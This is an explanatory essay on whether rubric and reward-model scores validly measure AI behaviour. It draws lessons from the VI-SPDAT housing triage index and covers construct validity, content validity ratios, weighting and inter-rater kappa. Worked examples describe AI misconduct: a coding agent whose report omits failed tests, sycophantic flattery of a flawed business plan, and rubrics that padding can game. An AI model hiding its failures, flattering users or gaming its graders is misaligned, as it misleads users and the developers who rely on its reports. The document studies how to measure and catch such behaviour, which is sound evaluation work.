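# Testing whether rubric scores for AI behavior measure what they claim, with lessons from housing triage indices

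## How triage indices and AI rubrics turn answers into a score

Developers of artificial intelligence want to know how their models behave, such as how honest a chatbot is or whether a coding agent admits its mistakes. They cannot measure these properties directly, so they usually use a rubric, a list of criteria by which a grader awards points to a response or to the transcript of a longer session. The grader is often another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge. Developers publish the scores as evaluation results and use similar scores to train models.

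Social services faced a similar problem earlier. Most American cities have far more homeless people than subsidized apartments. To help decide who gets one, many communities use a triage index, a scored questionnaire or statistical model that ranks people for scarce services. The most widely used is the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. Communities adopted it quickly, and when researchers later tested it, the results were generally poor.

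Each of these scores is meant to measure what psychologists call a construct, a property such as vulnerability or honesty. Whether a score measures its construct is an empirical question, and the methods for answering it come mostly from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing.

### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

Version 2 of the VI-SPDAT, released in 2015, usually takes under seven minutes to administer. Nearly every question takes a yes, a no or a single word, and the person being interviewed may refuse to answer any of them. Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, count 34 items in four domains. The tool has far fewer points than items because several questions often count toward a single point. The table follows the Canadian form of version 2.01, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability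 Index* (2015).

| Part of the form | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| History of housing and homelessness | 2 | Sleeping mostly outside shelters; six straight months of homelessness or three episodes |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with emergency services in six months; risk of harm; legal trouble; risk of exploitation |
| Socialization and daily functions | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic self-care; homelessness that began with a broken relationship or a family eviction |
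| Wellness | 6 | Physical health; substance use; mental health; all three of these together; problems with medication; abuse or trauma |

The scoring rules discard much of the detail in the answers. Five questions concern physical health, and answering yes to one earns the same score as answering yes to all five. For emergency services, the interviewer adds up hospital visits, ambulance rides, crisis calls, dealings with the police and nights in jail, and a total of four counts the same as a total of forty. But a person who scores for physical health, substance use and mental health gets a bonus point for "tri-morbidity", so three problems yield four points.

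The interviewer then adds up the points. A total of 0 to 3 means no housing intervention. A total of 4 to 7 leads to an assessment for rapid re-housing, which is a short-term rent subsidy. A total of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which is a lasting subsidy with support services. In an invented example, a woman of 45 sleeps in her car and has been homeless for eight months. She has gone to the emergency room four times since the spring, has a chronic lung condition, owes a former landlord money, has no activities in her week beyond getting by, and once lost an apartment over her drinking. Her total is 7. If she also mentions a prescription that she does not take, her total is 8, and she is assessed for permanent supportive housing instead of rapid re-housing.

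Sources disagree about the maximum score. Petry and colleagues give the range as 0 to 16, while the grand total on the Canadian form is 17. The four domains add up to 16 and the age point makes 17, which probably explains the difference. Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) describes version 1 as having 50 questions, a few of which the surveyor answered by observation, such as whether the person showed signs of severe mental illness. Its bands were 5 to 9 for rapid re-housing and 10 or more for permanent supportive housing, so a score of 8 fell in the rapid re-housing band under version 1 but in the permanent supportive housing band under version 2. OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) explains that version 3 added questions on eviction, gambling and hoarding but kept version 2's recommended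 ranges. Anyone comparing studies of "the VI-SPDAT" has to check which version the interviewers used.

### How the tool spread, and how its makers gave it up

The VI-SPDAT's ancestor, the Vulnerability Index, had the narrower purpose of finding the people on the street who were most likely to die. The survey was based on risk factors for early death identified in research on patients of Boston Health Care for the Homeless, including age, repeated hospital visits, liver or kidney disease and a history of frostbite. Community Solutions, a non-profit, used it in a national campaign to house 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. Meanwhile, OrgCode, a consulting firm, had developed the SPDAT, a longer assessment for trained staff, along with a short prescreen. According to Petry and colleagues, the Vulnerability Index and OrgCode's tools were merged into the VI-SPDAT in July 2013.

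The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds local services through regional planning bodies called Continuums of Care. A 2012 rule helped the VI-SPDAT spread by requiring each Continuum to use a standardized assessment tool. HUD did not prescribe one, and the VI-SPDAT was free, short and could be administered by volunteers. By 2015, communities in at least 39 states were using it, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022). Petry and colleagues cite a figure of more than one in four of the roughly 400 Continuums, which they think is too low because reporting was voluntary.

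In November 2014 HUD convened a panel of experts, including OrgCode's president, to discuss the tools then in use. HUD's *Assessment Tools for Allocating Homelessness Assistance* (2015) records a consensus that the evidence for them was not strong. The panel also noted that the Vulnerability Index might well identify the people most likely to die, but nobody knew whether permanent supportive housing helped those people most. Several participants thought a lottery would be the fairest way to allocate help. The federal requirement stayed in force, so every community still had to use some tool.

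Before version 3, OrgCode ran a trial with almost 800 homeless people in ten communities. Surveyors noted each person's score, how long the survey took, which questions people found hard and how they liked the survey, and 53 percent called it excellent. These notes help with wording, but they cannot show whether people with high scores need housing more than people with low scores. In 2021, Petry and colleagues wrote that the tool still had not undergone any rigorous psychometric testing.

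By then the VI-SPDAT was falling out of use. Hennepin County (2020), which includes Minneapolis, dropped it in March of that year, citing a study of racial bias and a concern that the interview traumatized people needlessly. In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* announced the start of the tool's phase-out. The firm said it would no longer promote or defend the tool and conceded that some of the criticism was right. A month later, OrgCode added that it had never intended the VI-SPDAT to address racial and gender inequities.

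According to Moses and Oliva, OrgCode's main complaint was that communities relied on the score alone instead of treating it as one piece of information among several. The complaint has some merit, but the 2014 manual had told communities that they could start with the VI-SPDAT alone and refer people straight to housing programs based on their scores, though it warned that this was less precise. Some communities have also been slow to stop using the tool. A staff script from San Diego's Regional Task Force on Homelessness (2025) still included the VI-SPDAT in the assessment for subsidized housing, and the Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care was only then moving to a replacement, according to its *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (2025).

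### How a rubric score is made

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. Some rubrics have a grade for each of several dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy. Others divide quality into yes-or-no propositions, and these most resemble the VI-SPDAT. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has 48,562 such criteria, all written by physicians.

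To score one response, the evaluator gives the LLM judge the user's request, the response and the criteria. The judge marks each criterion met (1) or unmet (0). A program multiplies each mark by the weight of its criterion, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights:

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here m is the mark, w the weight and n the number of criteria. The division puts every score between 0 and 1, so evaluators can average over prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Results tables usually show the average over hundreds or thousands of prompts. When a rubric also deducts points for errors, evaluators usually divide by the positive weights only and raise any negative result to zero.

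Suppose a developer wants to measure how honestly a coding agent reports on its work. In one test case, the agent has changed some code, and two of the program's tests now fail. The rubric for the agent's closing message has four criteria. Response A admits the failures but does not list the files, and Response B lists the files but does not mention the failures.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
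|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that two tests failed | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims no check that the agent did not run | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists the changed files | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a next step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The two responses seem to be ranked correctly, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, both would score 0.75, because each meets three of the four criteria. Even with the current weights, a message that hides the fact the user most needs still scores 0.6, because points for tidiness make up for the missing admission. Adding up points always allows this kind of compensation unless the rubric includes an exception.

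The VI-SPDAT fits the same formula, with every weight set to 1 and no division at the end. Its linked questions and tri-morbidity bonus affect only how the interviewer assigns the marks.

Splitting a judgment into small pieces also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2026) in which judges that graded a response as a whole, using a detailed rubric, outperformed judges that went criterion by criterion on tasks where completeness mattered. A large omission is easy to miss when each question covers one small point.

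### Reward models

A reward model also reduces a response to one number, but without a visible list of criteria. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have people, or another model, choose the better one in each pair. They then train a neural network to assign each response a number r, the reward, such that the rewards predict the choices. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

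P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means raising the reward of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one.

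The formula uses only the difference r₁ − r₂, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a rubric score of 0.8 means that the response met criteria carrying 80 percent of the weight. Because each comparison concerns a single prompt, the choices also don't determine how rewards for different prompts relate to each other. The construct is also less definite than a rubric's, because a reward model learns whatever influenced people's choices. If they favored long or confident answers, the model will tend to give those answers higher rewards.

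For reasons like these, Chen and colleagues prefer rubrics to single-number rewards as a training signal. One of their arguments is weaker than they suggest. They cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some true reward function. As Chen and colleagues present it, this limitation applies to rubrics at least as much as to reward models.

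Developers can use either kind of number as an evaluation result or as a training signal. To evaluate a finished model, they collect its responses, score them and report the average. In training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the rubric or reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A flaw in the score misleads people who read it as an evaluation result, and it can pass into the model's behavior when the score is used for training.

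### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when the grader, the occasion or the wording changes but the thing being graded does not. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the quality it is meant to measure. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms. Its readings are perfectly reliable but give no information about a person's weight. The book's AI example is a coding benchmark with excellent consistency statistics whose problems came from a popular tutorial site. Models that had trained on the site did best because they remembered the solutions. Validity still requires some reliability, because a score that varies at random cannot measure anything.

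Truong and Koyejo, following Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), treat validity as a property of particular claims rather than of the test itself. A VI-SPDAT score of 12 may be good evidence that a person reported many problems in one interview. The claim that permanent supportive housing will help this person more than it would help someone with a score of 6 needs separate evidence.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom defines validity more strictly. He considers a test valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Validity is then a yes-or-no fact, and evidence affects only how well we know it. The first requirement matters because a model might be candid about failed tests but evasive about its sources, in which case there may be no single quality of honesty for a score to measure. One way to test the causal requirement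 is to change the behavior on purpose and see whether the score changes. A developer who accepts the looser, claim-by-claim view can run the same experiment and treat the result as one more piece of evidence.

Truong and Koyejo sort the evidence into five kinds. Content evidence comes from people who know the subject and concerns whether the criteria cover the whole construct. For example, a safety test made up only of hostile prompts in English leaves out manipulation over many turns. Criterion evidence compares the score with something recorded independently of it. A researcher might compare VI-SPDAT answers with clinical measures of the same health problems, or wait a year and see who has returned to a shelter. The second comparison tests predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts independently recorded outcomes.

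Construct evidence, in the textbook's narrower sense, comes from how measures relate to each other. Two measures of the same construct should agree closely, and measures of different constructs should agree less. If an honesty rubric ranks models in the same order as a test of prose style, it is probably picking up style. External evidence shows whether a result carries over to other settings, such as from textbook questions to a clinic. Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people use the score. It is the most disputed kind because it moves the discussion from measurement to ethics and policy.

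A score can be wrong because it leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or because it also measures something else. Both errors are harder to deal with than random noise because they do not average out. If an LLM judge favors long answers, its mean score over ten thousand prompts will be very stable but too high for every long-winded model. Similarly, a housing questionnaire that relies on self-disclosure partly measures how willing people are to tell a stranger about drugs, debts and abuse.

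### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Triage indices and AI rubrics both add up a grader's marks on separate items and use the total in place of something nobody can observe. A good mark on one item can therefore offset a bad mark on another.

Triage indices and AI rubrics have similar histories, though the pressure to adopt them came from different sources. Federal rules pushed American communities toward a standardized triage tool before anyone had a well-tested one. AI developers turned to rubrics because open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could check responses against. Rubrics, too, came into use before some of the tools for testing them. By Chen and colleagues' account, the first benchmark for checking LLM judges criterion by criterion appeared in 2026, a year after HealthBench. Truong and Koyejo write that builders of AI benchmarks often skip expert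 review of coverage and use whatever data is at hand.

Both fields also use cut-offs to make decisions. The invented woman above was one answer away from a different kind of housing. For AI models, the cut-off may be a release threshold or a place on a leaderboard, and Truong and Koyejo complain that people base deployment decisions and policy arguments on rankings that cannot support them. Near a cut-off, even a small error in the score can change the decision, so the accuracy of the average score is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions.

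The first difference between triage indices and AI rubrics is that AI rubrics are easier to test repeatedly. A developer can give one model the same prompt thousands of times, vary the wording, or change the judge, and be sure that the model has not changed. By a second VI-SPDAT interview, a person's situation may have changed, and they remember the questions and may find them painful to answer again. Homelessness researchers have mostly had to rely on records of people who happened to be interviewed more than once. AI developers can design the experiment they want, so they have less excuse for not running it.

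Version 2 of the VI-SPDAT records what people report about themselves. An LLM judge has better evidence because it can examine the behavior directly, or at least as much of it as the transcript contains. Predictions are also harder to test in housing, because a high score can help a person get an apartment, which then changes the outcome the score was supposed to predict.

A VI-SPDAT score can determine whether someone sleeps indoors. People being scored have reasons to slant their answers, a right to refuse them, and a claim to the same treatment as anyone else in equal need. For these reasons, a standard procedure has some value even when it measures badly. Moses and Oliva point out that the historical alternative was the complete discretion of caseworkers, under which help could depend largely on which caseworker a person got. The panelists who favored lotteries went further, since a lottery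 treats everyone alike without measuring anything. Neither argument seems to justify a poor rubric for a language model, where the people with a claim to fair treatment are mainly the model's users. A judge that marks down good answers in a minority dialect harms those users through the model that the developer then trains or releases.

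## Define what the score measures, then check the criteria and weights

The first check needs no data. Before grading anything, the evaluator writes down the construct the score is meant to measure, how people should interpret the score, and what decision depends on it.

Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. This definition doesn't settle whether sycophancy includes praise for a bad poem or only false statements, or whether a model is sycophantic if it agrees with a mistaken user because it doesn't know the answer either. A developer might choose a narrower definition that other people can check. The score could be the share of factual questions on which the model endorses a mistake because the user believes it, and a model that scores above 0.25 would go back for more training.

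"Safety" is even vaguer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Foerster and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, calls for measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon, so someone first has to decide what matters.

The psychologist Samuel Messick called leaving out part of the construct "construct underrepresentation." A sycophancy test has this fault if it contains only factual questions and no requests for feedback on the user's own work. Measuring something extra is called "construct-irrelevant variance," and it happens when, for example, the judge counts a friendly tone as agreement. A test can have both problems, and the developer would then have to fix them separately, by adding feedback requests and by stopping the judge from penalizing friendliness.

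### The claims between a response and a decision

Michael Kane, another psychometrician, treats validation as an argument. A decision based on a set of answers depends on several claims, and each claim needs its own evidence. Kane usually calls the steps in this argument scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Suppose the developer writes 500 prompts in which a user asks a factual question and mentions a mistaken belief about the answer. An LLM judge marks every response that endorses the mistake. It marks 150 responses, so the model scores 0.30 and goes back for more training.

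Scoring turns the responses into a number. The number is valid only if the judge follows the rubric and the scoring rule fits the definition. People can check the judge by grading a sample themselves. The scoring rule doesn't fit the definition here, because it counts mistakes the model makes even when the user states no belief. When the developer asks the same 500 questions again without mentioning the user's belief, the model makes the same mistakes on 100 of them. Only about 50 of the 150 endorsements are therefore due to the user, and the corrected score is about 0.10. The model makes the other mistakes because it doesn't know the answers, and training against flattery won't fix that.

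Generalization is the step from these 500 prompts to all prompts of the same kind. If the prompts were a random sample, chance alone could move the original score of 0.30 by about four percentage points either way. A different judge or wording could move it further.

Extrapolation means using the model's scores on short factual questions to predict how it will behave with users. The model might stick to the correct boiling point of water when a user objects, but praise every business plan or give in after the third complaint. Adding more factual questions would not reveal these failures, so the developer needs scores from those other situations or records of real conversations.

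The decision step assumes that sending back models that score above 0.25 does more good than harm. But a model can earn a perfect score by contradicting every user. To rule this out, the developer has to add prompts in which the user is right and check that the model agrees.

### Rival accounts of what makes a score valid

An evaluator can use Kane's steps to identify which claims to defend, but the steps offer little help in defining sycophancy. Freiesleben (2026) raises this objection in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, which compares three accounts of validity for AI benchmarks.

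The strictest account is Borsboom's causal one, under which the attribute must exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this requires more than anyone can show about language models. Researchers who study the inside of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then claim to measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the models contain a matching mechanism.

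Messick and Kane's inferential account avoids the question of whether the construct exists. Its drawback, according to Freiesleben, is that it covers so much, including the ethics of using a score, that the construct itself gets little attention.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to observable behavior. An evaluator maps these relations before writing any test, then writes tests for narrow tasks, combines the results into scores for broader capabilities, and compares those scores across models. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model reasons very well but has a poor working memory, as some studies suggest, then either the tests are bad or the theory does not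 fit language models. An evaluator cannot tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

For sycophancy, the network might include the prediction that models which endorse users' false beliefs also abandon correct answers under pressure and praise an essay more when the user wrote it. Scores should be unrelated to response length. If endorsing false beliefs and overpraising users' essays were unrelated, the developer would be measuring two constructs and should report two scores.

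Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term can be defined this way. Freiesleben replies that psychologists had to work with thin networks because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas giving a model one more test is easy. That is true, but the correlations are calculated across models, and an evaluator may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. An evaluator studying reasoning can also start from a well-tested theory of human abilities, but there is no comparable theory for sycophancy or honesty, so the evaluator would be guessing at much of the network.

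The accounts are compatible in practice. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them, and Freiesleben grants that the inferential account has more to offer on legal and ethical questions about scores. For a developer making a decision, Kane's argument is probably the better frame, with the network serving as evidence for the extrapolation step.

### What "vulnerability" meant in the VI-SPDAT

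The VI-SPDAT's makers named vulnerability as the construct, but the word had at least three meanings. In the older Vulnerability Index, it meant the risk of dying. In the scoring bands, it meant how much housing help a person needs. Communities that sorted their waiting lists by score used it to mean priority.

These three meanings can rank the same people differently, and when they do, no single total can be correct for all three. Among three people seeking housing, for example, a man of 58 with advanced liver disease may be the most likely to die within a year. A woman who left a violent partner last night needs help soonest, though a few months' rent might be enough. A man who has lost two apartments because of untreated psychosis may have the greatest need for an apartment with a support worker.

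By a broad count, about 65 percent of the VI-SPDAT score comes from health-related items. The wellness part supplies only 6 of the 17 points, or 35 percent, so the broad count must include items from other parts, such as hospital visits. Weighting health heavily makes sense for predicting deaths, but it serves the woman in the example badly because most of her danger comes from another person.

The health items may not measure health well. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Thomas (2019) that compared VI-SPDAT results with established scales for trauma symptoms, addiction and psychiatric symptoms and found only very weak correlations. One reason may be that the answers also depend on how open clients are about their problems. Hiding a problem lowers a client's VI-SPDAT score, and a staff member in a Minnesota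 study recalled that clients had learned to hide problems because programs used to favor people without them.

Wilkey and colleagues also noticed that the tool scores vulnerability but recommends a type of housing, and they found no sign that the score was related to a person's ability to keep a particular type. The USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a report on a Los Angeles project, explains the problem by separating prioritization (deciding who gets attention first) from matching (deciding what they get). The VI-SPDAT's bands did both with one number. According to Marybeth Shinn and Molly Richard, whose 2022 article the report draws on, this assumes that a single scale of need corresponds to a single scale of service intensity, and randomized trials of housing programs do not support the assumption. They add that deciding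 who comes first is partly a matter of values. For example, the United States housed many veterans between 2010 and 2019 because policymakers had chosen to put veterans first.

### OrgCode's defense

OrgCode complained that communities relied on the VI-SPDAT score alone. It said the tool was a prescreen, meant for quickly deciding who should get the longer SPDAT assessment first. The firm was already making this argument in 2017, three years before it announced the phase-out.

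The form's instructions, which Wilkey and colleagues quote, give the defense some support because they present the survey as a way to help choose whom to assess fully first. Some communities did treat the score as one part of their process. San Diego's Regional Task Force on Homelessness tells its staff to start with ways of keeping people out of the homeless system and to leave the VI-SPDAT until last. Moses and Oliva report that other communities lacked proper training, partly because anyone could use the tool freely, and suggest that these communities may not have had the resources for a better process.

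A prescreen also needs less evidence than a ranking for housing. It might be enough to show that the short survey and the long assessment put people in roughly the same order.

Still, the 2014 manual undercuts this defense by allowing referrals based on the short survey alone. Errors can also do harm even when the tool is used only as a prescreen. The form recommends no housing intervention for anyone who scores 0 to 3, so a person who scores low by mistake may never get the longer assessment that could correct the score. Wilkey and colleagues say it is unclear how many communities gave anyone a fuller assessment.

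OrgCode also argued that the tool improved on earlier practice, when housing went to whoever arrived first, got lucky or behaved well. Being better than those methods would not show that the score measured the right thing.

### How Los Angeles chose its outcome and questions

The Los Angeles project, CESTTRR, ran from 2020 to 2023 and aimed to revise the VI-SPDAT for single adults. Its researchers first set up a Community Advisory Board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, and a planning group of public agencies and funders. In June 2021 they asked the board what the tool should predict, and explained the strengths and weaknesses of several options that county records could capture.

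The two groups settled on "adverse events". A person counted as having had one if, within two years of the interview, county records showed any of the following:

- an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility
- a crisis stay in a county mental health facility
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- death

The researchers chose the questions only after that. They linked 71,747 past VI-SPDAT interviews to the county records and had an algorithm give each question points according to how its answers related to adverse events. The algorithm kept only nine questions. Members of both groups, who knew homelessness well, thought this left out matters that an assessment of vulnerability had to ask about, so the researchers restored enough questions to bring the total to 19. According to the USC Center for AI in Society, the restored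 questions made little difference to the tool's accuracy.

Most of the 19 questions are worth one point, but having spent more than 24 hours in police custody in the past six months is worth five. On the VI-SPDAT, a night in jail counted as only one of the four emergency contacts needed for a single point. The revised tool predicted adverse events somewhat better than the original, with smaller racial gaps.

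The advisory board also reworded most of the questions to remove language that was unclear or likely to distress people. In a pilot with 49 clients, 90 percent thought the new version gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Such reactions matter for an interview about abuse and addiction, but like the satisfaction figures from OrgCode's own trial, they can't show that the score is right.

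Agreeing on adverse events gave the researchers something to test the score against, but did not settle whether those were the right events. County records miss visits to private hospitals, and a jail booking reflects police decisions as well as a person's circumstances. Adverse events also show who is at risk, not who would gain most from an apartment. The researchers acknowledge this last limit and describe the result as a vulnerability assessment, not a matching tool. They recommend no cut-off below which people become ineligible, and warn against assuming that adverse events are the right outcome for families or young people.

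An AI developer could work in the same order. For a coding agent's honesty, the outcome might be a failed test that the agent did not mention and a colleague later discovered. The developer would then look for criteria that identify reports with such omissions.

### Checking the criteria

Once the evaluator has fixed the construct, people who know the subject can judge whether the criteria fit it. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a simple statistic for this in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio (CVR) compares the votes with an even split:

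CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who say "essential". If four of five say so, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if all of them say so, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do.

Small panels give weak evidence because their members can agree by chance. If five experts answered by tossing coins, four or more would choose "essential" about 19 percent of the time, giving a ratio of at least 0.6. All five would do so about 3 percent of the time.

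The ratio also covers only the criteria already in the rubric. Every criterion can score well even if the rubric omits the most important requirement, and the omission does more damage if developers later train a model on the rubric. As a simple precaution, the experts can write down what the task requires before they see the rubric.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways an AI rubric can fail. Experts described what was wrong with 85 rubrics. A language model then proposed categories, which the experts revised over four rounds. The examples below are shortened versions of the paper's.

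| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Graders must rely on taste | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | Graders have nothing to check against | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices with no answer key |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "Clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" |
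| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a stated requirement | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The rubric is stricter than the task | Requiring one software library when another would do |
| Redundant | Two or more criteria reward the same thing | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | Ten pros and ten cons, with no check on relevance |
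| Misaligned | The rubric grades a different task | Academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | In a decision memo, 5 points for the filename and 1 for the decision |

The top three mainly make graders disagree. The other six affect what the score measures, even if every grader gives the same marks.

Aich and colleagues damaged good rubrics on purpose to find out whether simple statistics can reveal these failures. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a test of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. They introduced eight of the nine failures and tested the ninth, weighting, separately. Damaging half the criteria in each rubric produced 480 versions, and lighter and heavier damage to 15 of the rubrics produced another 240. For each of the 720 versions, they calculated 17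 measures, including the average CVR, the number of criteria and how relevant each criterion was to the task.

The average CVR fell most when the researchers damaged rubrics by replacing real requirements with hackable ones, such as keywords or minimum lengths, and it fell further as they replaced more of them. Merging criteria also damaged the rubrics but raised their average relevance, because a bundled criterion touches more of the task. Selecting rubrics by average relevance therefore tends to favor bundled criteria that are hard to grade.

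A simple classifier using the 17 measures identified the right failure 75 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics directly, was right 56.7 percent of the time, and it recognized undamaged rubrics as sound only 18 percent of the time. The comparison favors the classifier because the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version. A developer checking a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the 75 percent figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The result still suggests that asking a language model whether a rubric is good is a poor check by itself.

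### Checking the weights

A rubric can have good criteria and bad weights. In an invented example, a user asks whether a business plan is ready for investors, but its revenue forecast counts the same customers twice. A flattering response doesn't mention the error, while a candid one points it out but has no headings. Five experts have voted on which criteria are essential.

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | Weight | Flattering | Candid |
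|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the double counting | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests specific improvements | 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarizes the plan accurately | 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps an encouraging tone | 1 of 5 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses headings | 0 of 5 | −1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The flattering response fails the one criterion that every expert called essential, yet still scores 90 percent. It scores higher than the candid response because headings are worth three times as much as the warning, so a developer who used this rubric to measure sycophancy would be rewarding sycophancy.

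Aich and colleagues use two statistics that would catch the problem. The first is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion, meaning one with a CVR above zero. When all weights are positive, this share is 1 minus the smallest core weight divided by the total weight, which here is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The second is the rank correlation between the weights and the CVRs. It is 1 if the weights follow the experts' order exactly and negative if less essential criteria tend to carry more weight. Here it is about −0.47.

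Raising the first weight from 1 to 9 would lower the flattering response's score to 0.5 and raise the candid one's to 0.83. The developer could also fail any response that doesn't mention the error.

These statistics are needed because changing the weights does not change the text of the criteria. When Aich and colleagues shifted weight from core to minor criteria in another 105 rubric versions, 16 of their 17 original measures did not detect the change.

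They then looked for the same fault in the 60 original rubrics. On average, a response could fail one core criterion and still keep 95 percent of the score. This is less serious than it sounds, because each criterion in a long rubric carries little weight. If 20 essential criteria have equal weights, failing one lowers the score by only 5 percent. Together, the core criteria carried more than four fifths of the weight in the average rubric.

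The rank correlations between weight and CVR are more worrying. They averaged only 0.195 across the 48 rubrics for which Aich and colleagues could calculate them; in the other 12, every criterion had the same CVR. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, which means the rubric tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria.

However, GPT-5.5 cast all the votes on these criteria, playing five specialists it had invented for each task. For a review of emergency heart care, for example, it played a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The five votes are therefore not independent, and they contradict weights that came from human experts. Aich and colleagues repeated part of the damage experiment with three other models and got similar drops in CVR, but that check did not cover the finding about weights. The simulated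 panel, rather than the human experts, may be wrong in some of the 10 rubrics. Having human specialists vote on the criteria in those rubrics would be a cheap way to find out.

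## Measure how much the score depends on the grader and the day

Once the criteria and weights are sound, an evaluator can start grading. The next check is reliability, meaning whether the same response would get the same score if it were graded again.

Retest reliability is how well scores match when the same grader grades the same thing twice. Inter-rater reliability is how well scores match when two graders grade it independently. Both tests are easy to run with an LLM judge, because the evaluator can send the same transcript to that judge again or to a second one. In homeless services, both tests require a second interview.

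### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two graders agree, but it is misleading when nearly every case passes. Suppose two LLM judges check 100 of the coding agent's closing messages for honesty. Each judge passes 90, and the two give the same verdict on 90 of the 100.

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
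| Judge 1 fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two judges that passed 90 percent of messages at random would both pass 81 of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is so low here because, as the table shows, the judges agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that at least one of them failed. Those 15 are the messages a developer looking for dishonesty cares about most.

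Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If each judge had passed 50 messages and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from test sets with very different failure rates is therefore risky, and publishing the whole table is safer. For ordered grades, such as 1 to 6, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts a two-grade disagreement four times as much as a one-grade disagreement.

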